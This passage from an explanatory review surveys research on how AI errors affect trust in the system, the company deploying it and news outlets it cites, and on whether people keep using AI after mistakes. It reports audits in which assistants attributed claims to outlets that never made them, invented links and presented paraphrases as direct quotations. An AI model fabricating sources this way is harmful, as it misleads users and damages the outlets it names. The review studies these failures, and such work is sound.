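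Manoli and colleagues see a tension between their first experiment and the findings on government algorithms. They suggest that personal assistants are a narrow enough group to seem as uniform as chatbots. This can't be the whole explanation, because officials who calculate unemployment benefits are also a narrow group, yet people generalised less from them than from algorithms. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because opinions of chatbots fell more than opinions of human assistants in the first experiment too, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

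### The company behind the system

Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, asked how people judge a brand after an error by its algorithm or by its staff. In a preliminary study, 403 people read about HMS Investments, a fictional company. When nothing had gone wrong, they rated the company about equally whether it relied on algorithms (5.55) or employees (5.31). When an error had lost customers money, the average rating was 4.55 if an algorithm had made it and 3.63 if a financial manager had, drops of about 1.0 and 1.7 points.

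Two further studies measured people's behaviour rather than their opinion of the brand. In one, an electronics retailer had raised money to fight Covid-19 with an advertisement about the "Chinese virus". The 157 participants could donate some of their $1.50 pay to the World Health Organization through the retailer. They gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had (d = 0.38). In the other, a website's bad financial advice had cost poor couples money. Participants who thought an algorithm was responsible then contributed an average of 3.2 pieces of career advice to the site, compared with 2.5 among those who thought an employee was (d = 0.34).

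Srinivasan and Abi then looked for conditions that would remove this leniency. The table shows average opinions of the brand, with higher numbers more favourable. The effect sizes are again calculated from the published results, and a negative value means opinions of the brand were less favourable after the algorithm's error than after the human one.

| Error and number of people | Condition | Algorithm erred | Human erred | d |
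|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment losses (372) | Ordinary algorithm | 4.25 | 3.63 | 0.34 |
| | Algorithm called "Charles" | 3.74 | 3.63 | 0.06 |
| Offensive posts on Twitter (310) | Ordinary algorithm | 4.76 | 4.20 | 0.36 |
| | Learning algorithm | 4.21 | 4.20 | 0.01 |
| Bad clothing choices (328) | Stylist chose alone | 3.82 | 3.37 | 0.41 |
| | Stylist worked with the customer | 3.41 | 3.48 | −0.07 |
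| Unfair university admissions (400) | Error in test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 | 0.30 |
| | Error in judging personality | 3.76 | 4.28 | −0.31 |
| Faulty cruise control (368) | More technological supervision promised | 4.71 | 4.15 | 0.34 |
| | More human supervision promised | 4.13 | 4.63 | −0.31 |

The brand lost its advantage when the system had a human name, could learn or interacted with the customer, but it did not fare significantly worse than after a human error. It did fare worse only when the system judged personality or when human supervision was promised.

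The bank's chatbot learned from data, talks to customers and may well have a name. Any one of these features was enough to remove the leniency in these studies, so the bank probably shouldn't expect customers to forgive the chatbot's mistake more readily than a clerk's. The experiments used short descriptions of algorithms, though, and no participants talked to a chatbot.

Srinivasan and Abi attribute the leniency to a belief that algorithms are less able to think and plan, and so are less responsible for harm. Ratings from 251 people who read about the faulty cruise control partly support this. The same belief would also explain why people criticise the brand more when the algorithm is humanlike. But the reversal in university admissions may instead have occurred because people blamed the university for letting an algorithm judge personality at all. Attribution theory predicts such a reaction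 if people think the host could have foreseen the problem. The study measured opinions of the university but not the reasons for them, so it can't separate the two explanations.

Blaming an algorithm less may not help the company, since the blame could pass to whoever chose to use it. Manoli and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people blamed service robots less than the firms that deployed them. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where the blame goes when people can no longer assign it to the AI, in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*. They had 199 Americans act as jurors in two of four cases involving generative AI, including one about lost data and one about a weight-loss plan. Participants divided the fault between the victim, the person using the AI, the organisation that deployed it and the AI itself.

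About 36% of the participants assigned some fault to the AI. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the relevant judgements, depending on how Nguyen and colleagues calculated it. The host therefore did not always take on all the blame first assigned to its system. In the bank's case, some might blame the customer for not checking the figure. But legal fault is different from trust, and a juror who assigned the bank only part of the fault might still not want an account there.

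There is little direct evidence on how generative chatbots affect their hosts' reputations. Blanchard and colleagues note that few researchers have studied how a company's branding affects users' judgement of an AI's answers. However, participants in the apology study by Ashktorab and colleagues did distinguish between the code, the programmer and the company as possible culprits.

### A human adviser's error and an AI's correction

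A host's system may include people as well as AI. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, tested what happens when a human makes a mistake and an AI catches it. Their 157 participants played students planning a semester's courses with a human adviser. For about half of them, the adviser missed that they had chosen an invalid course. The adviser then found the problem by checking a rule book, an AI assistant found it when the adviser asked for a check, or an AI monitoring the conversation flagged it automatically. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

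The adviser still lost trust after an error, which accounted for 12% of the variation in how trustworthy people found the adviser and 15% of the variation in their willingness to use the adviser again. How the AI stepped in made no significant difference. People did not trust the AI significantly more when it had caught an error than when there was no error to catch. They rated the adviser and AI as a team somewhat less trustworthy after an error, even though the team had corrected it.

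Going by the averages, the AI may have softened the penalty. Willingness to use the adviser again, on a seven-point scale, fell by 2.0 points when no AI was involved, 1.2 when the adviser consulted one, and 0.6 when the AI stepped in by itself. Each group had only 22 to 29 people, so these differences could be due to chance, but the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. A further analysis favoured the conclusion that the kind of intervention didn't matter, but it compared only the versions with an AI, so it doesn't show whether having one was better than having none.

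In this experiment, advisers who found their own mistake lost the most trust on average, whereas in Sen and Lee's experiment a chatbot that corrected itself kept more credibility than one that someone else corrected. This may be because people expect a professional adviser to know the rules already, and watching the adviser look them up reminds people that the adviser didn't. Kim and colleagues conclude that people continued to hold the adviser responsible, but they inferred this from the trust ratings and didn't ask participants who was responsible.

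### Whether the findings conflict

People can judge a company less harshly for an algorithm's error than for an employee's, yet lose more trust in other algorithms than they would in other employees. These findings are compatible because the participants were making different kinds of judgment. Those who rated brands were judging a company for a past error, which depends partly on fault. Those who rated other agencies' algorithms were predicting future mistakes, which depends on how alike the systems seem. Someone who sees an algorithm as a tool without intentions could be lenient with the company and still expect similar tools to fail elsewhere.

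Longoni and colleagues compared the two kinds of spillover in a study with 299 people, who read about an algorithm, a person or a brand making an error in unemployment benefits. They thought another algorithm was more likely to make such an error (5.14) than another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21). But most assumed that people had made the brand's error, so the study doesn't show how far a failure spreads when a brand's own algorithm is at fault, as with the bank's chatbot.

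Another of their studies is harder to reconcile with leniency towards the host. Two hundred people read that an algorithm or an employee at one police department had failed in work to prevent child abuse, then rated how much they would trust a different department that used an algorithm or a person for the same work. Trust averaged 2.52 for the algorithm and 4.02 for the person, a large difference (d = 1.13). So a host that had made no mistake was trusted less when it used an algorithm. But expected errors accounted for only about a quarter of this gap. Many people may not want an algorithm to make decisions about child abuse, regardless of what happened at another department. The work also calls for personal judgement, as in the admissions study where the brand did worse after an algorithm's error.

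The results on human supervision conflict. Longoni and colleagues recommend emphasising human oversight. In their study of 304 people, participants who had read about a failed algorithm expected fewer errors from another one if it would only assist a human decision-maker (4.30) than if it would decide alone (5.39). Srinivasan and Abi advise companies not to publicise human supervision after an algorithm's error, because people thought less of a car maker when it promised more supervision than when it promised better technology.

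The results may differ because people were judging different things. Oversight might make a second agency's decisions seem safer, while the car maker's promise of human supervision might seem like the wrong fix for a software fault. After a human error, opinions were slightly better when the company promised human supervision, so people may have preferred a fix that matched the cause. To find out whether the bank should announce that staff will check its chatbot's answers, researchers would need to measure both how accurate people expect the answers to be and what they think of the bank. None of these experiments had the same people rate the system that failed, its host and other systems.

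### From written scenarios to customers' behaviour

People who read a scenario are usually not customers of the company in it. HMS Investments is fictional, so no participant had lost money with it or had an account to close. The bank's customer has years of experience with her bank, which might make one mistake matter less, and moving her savings would take some effort. Someone who needs disability benefits also has a strong reason to apply, whether a person or an algorithm calculates them. Even after reading about a failed algorithm, participants were on average more likely than not to say they would apply.

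The scenarios also told readers who or what had made the mistake, whereas a customer who receives a wrong bill may not know whether software or a clerk produced it. Many readers seem to have found the distinction hard to keep in mind even when told. Manoli and colleagues excluded about 18% of their recruits, mainly for failing a question about whether the assistant was human or AI. In the study of the Covid-19 advertisement, people who had read that algorithms designed it still rated the error as largely a human one (5.8 out of 7, compared with 6.3 when managers had designed it).

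Stated intentions can also differ from behaviour, as they did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. The donations and career advice are better evidence because participants gave up money or effort, but the amounts were small and they made the choice only once. Giving a few cents less to charity through a retailer doesn't show that a person would shop elsewhere.

Nearly all these measurements came minutes after people read about the failure, when they had little else to judge by. Manoli and colleagues suggest testing people again weeks or months later. By then the bank's customer might have forgotten the mistake, or she might have told her friends about it and opened an account at another bank.

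## Surveys and audits on news outlets named in wrong AI summaries

AI assistants sometimes credit a news outlet with something it did not report. Unlike a bank that chose its chatbot, the outlet has no part in the conversation and may never learn that the assistant used its name. Broadcasters who tested four assistants in 2025 found many such cases. In surveys, many people say they would hold the outlet responsible or trust it less. But they were asked to imagine the mistake, and nobody seems to have measured whether a wrong summary lowers trust in the outlet it names.

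### How often assistants misrepresent the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest test, which the EBU published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions about the news, in 14 languages. At the time, the free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and the free Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Journalists at each broadcaster rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and other qualities. They rated more than 3,000 answers, including those to optional local questions, but the main results use only the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

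The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of these answers, and a significant problem with sourcing in 31%.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

More than half of the serious sourcing problems came from Gemini. The average for the other three assistants was 18%.

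The 31% includes answers that gave no sources at all, so it is not a rate of misattribution. The journalists also counted how often an answer contained a false or uncheckable claim about where its information came from, typically a phrase like "according to RTVE and other sources" with no link to RTVE, the Spanish broadcaster. They found such claims in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's, or at most about one answer in six overall. One Gemini answer to the Canadian broadcaster CBC, for example, included the claim that "CBC News emphasizes" the role of climate change in the Los Angeles fires. None of the answer's five links led to CBC, and CBC's journalists could find no source for the statements other than interviews with experts.

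Other misattributions came with a link to the outlet. Perplexity said that the German news programme Tagesschau describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the page it cited did not contain this. It also rewrote a union leader's words from a BBC article and presented the result as a direct quotation. It found nothing on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. A BBC/EBU toolkit that accompanied the audit also lists the wrong attribution of secondary or syndicated material.

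A reader who opens the link can discover some of these errors and see that the outlet was not at fault. But checking could also make the outlet look worse, because several assistants invented links that seemed to lead to the broadcasters' own websites. NRK, the Norwegian broadcaster, pointed out that on divisive topics a dead link might make readers think it had removed an article without explanation.

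The audit may overstate how often this happens in everyday use. The broadcasters began each question with a request such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its work. Assistants that receive no such request may name nobody. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* had compared eight AI search engines and judged them all bad at citing news. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, analysed about 14,000 answers to users' own questions from March and April of that year and found that 30% cited no web page. For Gemini the figure was 92%. (An answer without a link can still name an outlet in its text.)

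The choice of questions also made a large difference. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

Journalists also notice things that readers would miss. RTVE objected that ChatGPT had said the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", when the article it cited suggested that he lacked "preparation". Few readers would see a mistake there, let alone think less of RTVE for it. The journalists were also judging how AI companies treated their own employers' work while some of those employers were in dispute with the companies. The BBC had threatened Perplexity with legal action, and CBC/Radio-Canada was among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. The report's many examples leave little doubt that misattribution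 was common, but less involved judges might have called fewer of the problems significant.

### Newer assistants

The BBC had run a similar test of the same four assistants in December 2024. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237 within six months. That drop is too large to be due to chance, and it came even though the BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first test and free versions of all four in the second. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance.

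Chatbots in 2026 do much better on simple facts. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on each day's BBC News stories in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Four chatbots answered more than 90% correctly, with Gemini 3 Flash the best at 95.6%. GPT-5 scored 85%, and the older GPT-4o mini scored 69%. In a one-day check in April, the chatbots got 87% right when given answer options and about 71% without them.

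These percentages can't be compared with the audit's 45%, because Suzgun and colleagues checked one fact per answer, while the broadcasters' journalists looked for any significant fault in the whole answer, including its sources.

When the chatbots were wrong, it was usually because they had not found the right article. Suzgun and colleagues attributed 39% of the errors to failing to find relevant material and 33% to using a different source on the same subject, with different details. Only 3% came from misreading the right article. In one case, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. Chatbots answered 10–12%, a figure from English-language sources that covered a different scope and period.

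Errors of this kind could harm an outlet even when the chatbot accurately reports what the outlet published, because the user had asked about something slightly different. If the user later learns the correct figure, the outlet looks wrong too, and opening the link would seem to confirm the mistake.

It is also hard to predict which outlet a chatbot will name. Every question came from a BBC story, yet Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while three of the other chatbots did so in fewer than 1%. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from collecting its articles, and Suzgun and colleagues think the rates differ partly because only some companies comply. The chatbots cited the English Wikipedia more than any other website, even though five of the six BBC services publish in other languages. An outlet that blocks AI companies may therefore be blamed less often for wrong answers, but it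 also loses credit for right ones.

More accurate assistants should produce fewer wrong summaries, but each wrong summary may do more harm to the outlet it names. Suzgun and colleagues observe that a 5% failure rate encourages reliance in a way that a 30% rate does not. Readers who think an assistant rarely errs also have more reason to suspect the outlet when a summary is wrong, as in the blame calculation. The harm to outlets may therefore shrink more slowly than the number of errors.

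Accuracy also depends on the user's question. When Suzgun and colleagues added a false detail to their questions, as someone who misremembers a story might, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%. The most easily misled chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

Tests from August 2026 looked at how assistants handle false stories already in circulation. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports on a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites. Popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. But Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims to its staff both before and after it had published articles about those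 claims, so an outlet that publishes a correction cannot count on assistants to pass it on. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, adds that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement, which is harder for a reader to spot than a wrong number.

### Whom people say they would blame

Alongside its audit, the EBU drew on *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*, a survey of 2,000 UK adults that the BBC and the polling company Ipsos published at the same time. Ponsford (2025) quotes most of the figures on responsibility in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, and the EBU gives the figure on trust.

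| What people said | Share of UK adults |
|---|---|
| They would trust the original news source less if an AI news summary contained errors | 42% |
| AI providers should ensure that answers are accurate and of good quality | 36% |
| They instinctively agree that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news | 35% |
| The government or regulators should set and enforce rules | 31% |
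| News providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name | 23% |

These figures are easy to confuse. Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* puts the share of UK adults who completely trust AI to summarise information accurately at 42%, but the EBU puts it at just over a third.

The three figures that concern news outlets measure different things, so they differ by far more than the margin of error, which is about 2 percentage points in a sample of 2,000. The 35% reflects an instinctive reaction about blame, while the 23% is about who should be responsible for the quality of AI answers. The 23% and the figures for AI providers and regulators add up to 90%, so people may have had to choose one answer. If so, 23% is the share who put news providers first, and others may also think that outlets have some responsibility.

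Only the 42% is about trust, and it reflects how people predict they would react. A person could give any combination of these answers. The bank's customer might think it unfair to hold the Evening Gazette responsible for what a chatbot says but still trust the newspaper a little less afterwards. Or she might think that newspapers should do more to protect their names but trust this one as much as before.

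The wording may also have raised the 35%. "AI-generated news" could mean a chatbot's summary of a BBC article or an article that the BBC had produced with AI, and nearly everyone would expect the BBC to answer for mistakes in the second. People in Britain were aware of that possibility. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, another survey of 2,000 UK adults for the BBC, conducted in April and May 2025, found that 78% preferred online news written by humans. Most looked to government and independent regulators to govern AI in the media, but Ipsos reports that they still held media brands directly responsible.

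Some loss of trust in the outlet would be reasonable, because the error in a summary may have come from the original article. The 42% would be evidence of unfair blame only if people had known the article was correct.

The figure also doesn't measure how much trust people would lose. "Less" could mean anything from a moment's doubt to a cancelled subscription. People's answers about a newspaper may also differ from their behaviour, as participants' stated intentions did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

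The BBC also has an interest in the result. Apple's AI had already put false headlines under the BBC's name, and the EBU and BBC used the survey to argue that AI companies and regulators should act. This is no reason to doubt the numbers, but it may have affected which ones the two organisations emphasised. In the same survey, most people did not say they would trust the original outlet less, and more people expected AI companies than news providers to keep answers accurate.

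### From the outlet to the answer

Trust in an outlet can also affect trust in the AI answers that cite it. *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for AOP, a publishers' association. When people completely trusted the source an AI answer cited, more than 90% trusted the answer, compared with around 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted the source and around 10% when they completely distrusted it.

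Reeves concludes that a respected outlet's name makes an AI answer more believable. That is plausible, and publishers who want AI companies to pay for their articles have good reason to stress it. But the survey shows only a correlation, which could also arise if some people are generally more trusting, or if believing an answer makes people think better of its source. If the last explanation is even partly right, an answer that turns out to be wrong could also lower opinions of the source.

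If a trusted name does make an answer more believable, misattribution misleads people most when the outlet has a good reputation. The bank's customer would probably have been slower to believe the €150,000 guarantee if the chatbot had credited the figure to an anonymous blog. But a good reputation should also protect the outlet once the mistake is discovered, because a reader who has seen hundreds of accurate articles in the Evening Gazette has good reason to suspect the chatbot first.

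In the same survey, 37% of people did not know that AI tools sometimes fabricate information or sources. If a chatbot credited a wrong figure to a newspaper, these people would probably blame the newspaper, because they would not know that the chatbot could have made it up.

### The missing experiment

An experiment could settle much of this by measuring trust in a named outlet before and after people see an AI misrepresent it, but none seems to exist. Research on trust in news and AI has often dealt with outlets' own use of the technology. For instance, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026) tested how the amount of detail about AI use in news writing affects readers' trust, using articles from outlets such as the BBC and CNN that the researchers had reworked with ChatGPT. Readers can hold an outlet's decision to use AI against it, but an outlet misquoted by a chatbot has made no such decision.

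In a simple experiment, participants would rate their trust in several real outlets, read an AI summary that names one of them, and then learn that the summary is wrong. Some would hear nothing more, some would hear that the original article was right, and some would hear that the article itself contained the error. Everyone would then rate the same outlets again. If trust in the named outlet fell even among people who knew its article was right, that would be unfair spillover. If it fell only among those who had heard nothing more, they might have been allowing for the chance that the outlet was at fault. Ratings of the outlets the summary did not name would show whether the mistake had made people more distrustful of news in general.

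Such an experiment would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (d = 0.2). One wrong summary might have less effect than that on trust in a newspaper participants have known for years, so researchers would probably need to show them several, or use an outlet they had never heard of. Measuring trust again after a few weeks would also help, because people may remember seeing something false with the Gazette's name on it but forget that a chatbot wrote it.

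### Whether readers would find out who was wrong

The harm a misattribution does also depends on how many people see it, notice the mistake and trace it to the assistant. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people across its international survey use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source of news, so most users have other contact with news outlets that could correct a false impression.

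Suzgun and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which about half of US adults who got news from chatbots said they had come across information they believed was inaccurate. About a third found it hard to tell what was true. Respondents may have doubted some correct information, and they will have missed some real errors.

Most people are wary of chatbots as a source of news, which should direct some of the blame for errors towards the AI. In the Reuters Institute's survey, only 20% said they trusted news from chatbots, while 37% trusted most news most of the time. The share of UK adults who completely trust AI summaries is higher, at a third, but summarising information is a narrower task than providing news, and the surveys covered different countries. Trust in news from chatbots is also much higher among people who use them (44%) than among people who do not (17%), so the readers most likely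 to see a misattribution are the least likely to suspect the assistant.

In the 27 countries where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and a little under half of them (4% of people) said they always or often clicked through to the original source. The main reason they gave for clicking was to get more detail, but they were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or learn more about its source. In the AOP survey, almost half of those who trusted a cited source said they would click on at least one link.

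A third of people who get news from chatbots told the Reuters Institute that they ask the chatbot how reliable a news source is. This could add to the problem, because someone who began to doubt the Evening Gazette might ask the same chatbot that had misquoted it.

People may also overstate how often they check. The Reuters Institute warns that respondents can misremember or give the answer that makes them look conscientious, so records of what people click on are better evidence than their own accounts.

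## Records of everyday use: whether people leave after seeing mistakes

In experiments, people who saw an AI make mistakes often relied on it less afterwards. Outside the laboratory, use of AI has grown quickly even though people keep finding errors in it. Among software developers, for example, use grew between 2024 and 2025 while trust in its accuracy fell. Mistakes may still have an effect, but the surveys behind these trends can't show how many people stopped using AI after a bad answer, because they don't follow the same people from year to year.

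### What a record of overrides can show

More direct evidence can come from workplaces where software makes recommendations and staff can override them. A retailer might let shop managers change the prices or orders its software suggests, and a hospital might let doctors reject a suggested diagnosis. If the software stores every recommendation and override, researchers don't have to depend on what people remember. But it is hard to tell whether a mistake led to later overrides, because whatever caused the mistake may also have caused the overrides.

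Suppose, as an invented example, that software tells each shop in a supermarket chain how much bread to order, and that managers normally override 10% of its recommendations. One week it orders far too little for some shops. Over the next month, the managers of those shops override 25% of its recommendations, so the mistake seems to have cost it a lot of trust. But perhaps the software went wrong because people had moved into new housing nearby. Its recommendations would then stay too low, and the managers would be right to change them. In other shops near new housing, where the software made no such mistake, overrides rise from 10% to 20%. The difference between the two increases is a better estimate of the mistake's effect:

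(25 − 10) − (20 − 10) = 5 percentage points

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that overrides in the two groups of shops would have risen equally without the mistake. That is easier to believe if the cause of the mistake was unrelated to the shops, such as a software fault that doubled the orders of a random few for one day. Researchers could also compare managers who saw the mistake with colleagues in the same shops who were on holiday at the time.

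Even a reliable estimate would not show whether the managers had become better at spotting bad recommendations or had started to distrust all of them. Researchers would also need to know which recommendations were right. Unsold loaves and empty shelves give some indication. In medicine it is often harder to tell, because if a doctor rejects a recommended treatment, nobody learns how the patient would have done with it.

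Employees may also have to keep using software they distrust. People who choose to use a chatbot can leave, and surveys give a rough idea of whether they do.

### Developers: more use, less trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveys developers every year. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow asked from 2023 to 2025, "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" In 2026, it asked, "Do you currently use AI tools or AI agents in your role at work?"

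| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 62% | 79% | 83% |
| View them favourably | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| View them unfavourably | 6% | 20% | 22% |
| Trust their accuracy | 43% | 33% | Different question |
| Distrust their accuracy | 31% | 46% | Different question |

The figures for the fall in trust come from The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, and those for the rise in distrust come from Esther Shein's TechRepublic article, *Stack Overflow: Stark Increase in Developers' Distrust of AI Tools* (2025). Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives different figures for trust, a fall from 40% to 29%, perhaps because it leaves out the few people who said they trusted AI highly. The drop is about ten points either way.

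Part of that drop may come from a change in the survey. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), which supplies the 2024 and 2025 figures on use and attitudes, notes that the 2025 survey added a neutral option that redistributed the answers about trust. This could reduce the share who trust AI without anyone changing their mind. But it should also have reduced the share who distrust AI, which instead rose by 15 points, while the share who gave neither answer fell from 26% to 21%. At least some of the shift towards distrust therefore looks real. Trust also fell among people learning to code, from 49% to 37%, even as their use of AI rose from 63% to 73%.

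Stack Overflow attributes the decline to mistakes. In 2025, the most common frustration, named by 45% of developers, was answers that are "almost right, but not quite", and 66% said they were spending more time fixing such code. This explanation is plausible but untested. Stack Overflow first asked about frustrations in 2025, so it has no earlier figures for comparison. The published totals also don't show whether the developers who spent the most time on repairs trusted AI least, but researchers could check this using the individual responses, which Stack Overflow releases.

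In 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) asked instead how much people trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents" as part of their workflow, and offered different answers:

| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 people |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
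| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that begin "I trust it" and reports that 87% had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The comparison is misleading because a developer who said in 2025 that they distrusted AI's accuracy could give the first of those answers in 2026 without having changed their mind. The share with a favourable view of AI rose only from 60% to 62%, which suggests a much smaller change.

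The people who answer may also have changed. Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% said they were visiting the site less for simple questions. Developers who are happy with AI's answers have less reason to visit, so they are less likely to see the survey, and this could make developers as a whole look more sceptical than they are. The survey received 30,903 responses in 2026, down from the 49,009 that ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives for 2025.

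### The public: more use, but no clear trend in trust

The polling company YouGov has surveyed about 2,000 people per country each year since 2024 for the Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. The samples match each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and region, but they come from online panels that people choose to join. The institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covered Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US, and its *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) added Australia, Finland and Norway. The table shows how many people in the original six countries said they had used generative AI. The 2026 figures come from fg-zettelkasten's research notes on the second report, which have the same title (2026).

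| Use of generative AI | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Daily | 7% | 16% | 28% |
| Weekly, to get news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

These surveys show that use grew while many people had little trust in AI, but they don't show that trust fell. In 2025, 29% of people said they trusted ChatGPT and 17% distrusted it, while most had no firm opinion or had never heard of it. In every country except Argentina, more people trusted the news than trusted ChatGPT. Among people who had seen an AI-generated answer in a search engine, 50% said they trusted such answers, but the Reuters Institute had not asked about them in 2024. According to fg-zettelkasten, users' trust in AI output was high in 2026.

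The Reuters Institute's separate survey of news audiences found that people who trust chatbots are several times more likely to use them for news. Countries with more trust in chatbots also have more users, and the link is much stronger than it is for social media. The Institute suggests this is because people often come across news on social media by accident, but have to decide to ask a chatbot for it. The link between trust and use would fit with mistakes driving people away, since those who lost trust would stop asking. But it would also appear if distrustful people had never started using chatbots, or if people came to trust chatbots by using them.

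### Why use can grow without trust

One reason is convenience. In the 2026 results that fg-zettelkasten reports, 64% of users gave convenience as a reason for using AI, and only 21% gave reliability. A respondent in 2025 told the Reuters Institute that AI search answers were fast and "usually close to what I'm looking for".

A simple calculation shows how convenience can keep people using a system they trust less. Suppose a right answer saves someone 10 minutes and a wrong one costs them 15, because they have to notice the error and start again. If the system is right with probability p, the average saving in minutes is

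10p − 15(1 − p) = 25p − 15

Using the system saves time on average whenever its accuracy, p, is above 60%. Someone who lowers their estimate of its accuracy from 90% to 80% after seeing a few mistakes still expects to save 5 minutes per question, down from 7.5, so they are right to keep using it. Their trust rating in an experiment would fall, but a record of their visits would show no change.

People may also use AI mostly where its mistakes are easy to find or do little harm. Almost half of developers said in 2026 that they trust AI when they can easily verify its output. Stack Overflow reports that when developers write software with AI, 67% use it to generate code in areas they know and 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) describes a smaller survey on how developers learn, in which only 1% used AI alone and 58%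 used it with technical documentation. A developer who has learned which tasks to keep away from AI might trust it less than before and still use it more often. The surveys fit this explanation well, but they rely on what people say they do and don't measure whether they catch the errors.

Some people who gave up on a chatbot in 2024 may have returned in 2026 because better models made fewer mistakes. The tools developers used also changed between surveys. In 2025, 31% of developers used AI agents, and 59% did in a smaller Stack Overflow survey in April 2026. None of these surveys measured how often the tools were wrong, so they can't show how much of the growth is due to better answers.

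Lack of alternatives probably matters more for some people than for others. The graduate students Pal and colleagues interviewed used AI they doubted because they were embarrassed to ask a teaching assistant. Developers seem to have more choice, since 83% still look for answers online and 70% ask an AI. But AI is becoming harder to leave behind, even for people who go back to search engines. In 2026, 57% of the public said they had seen an AI summary in their search results, according to fg-zettelkasten. The figures for weekly use count only standalone tools, so a person who abandons a chatbot after a mistake but still reads AI summaries would count as having left.

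Finally, new users may outnumber the people who leave. Weekly use in the six countries rose from 34% in 2025 to 51% in 2026. If the population stayed roughly the same, the share who joined was 17 percentage points larger than the share who left. At one extreme, nobody left and 17% of the population joined. At the other, all 34% stopped and a different 51% started. Neither is realistic, but the totals alone can't rule out a large number of people leaving.

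Newcomers can also lower average trust among users without anyone losing faith in AI. Suppose a chatbot has 20 users and 15 of them trust it. A year later, another 20 people have joined because their friends or employers use it, and only 7 of them trust it. Trust among users has fallen from 75% to 55%. Conversely, average trust can rise when disappointed users leave, even if nobody who stays trusts the chatbot more. Such departures may help explain why Stack Overflow found that 71% of developers who use AI daily view it favourably, compared with 62% of all developers.

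Convenience has the most direct support of these explanations, because users gave it as a reason. Researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly to separate the effects of mistakes, better models and new users. They could ask whether people had noticed a mistake since the last survey, then check usage records to see whether those who had were more likely to leave. Even then, people who noticed mistakes might differ from the rest, such as by using AI more or knowing more about the subject.

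Such a study would also miss the mistakes nobody noticed. A developer whose AI-written code contains an undiscovered security flaw may happily use the tool every day, and the bank's customer may praise the chatbot as long as she believes her savings are safe. If users' trust rises in future surveys, it could be because AI makes fewer mistakes or because the remaining ones are harder to spot.

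## Documented incidents: who answered for the mistake

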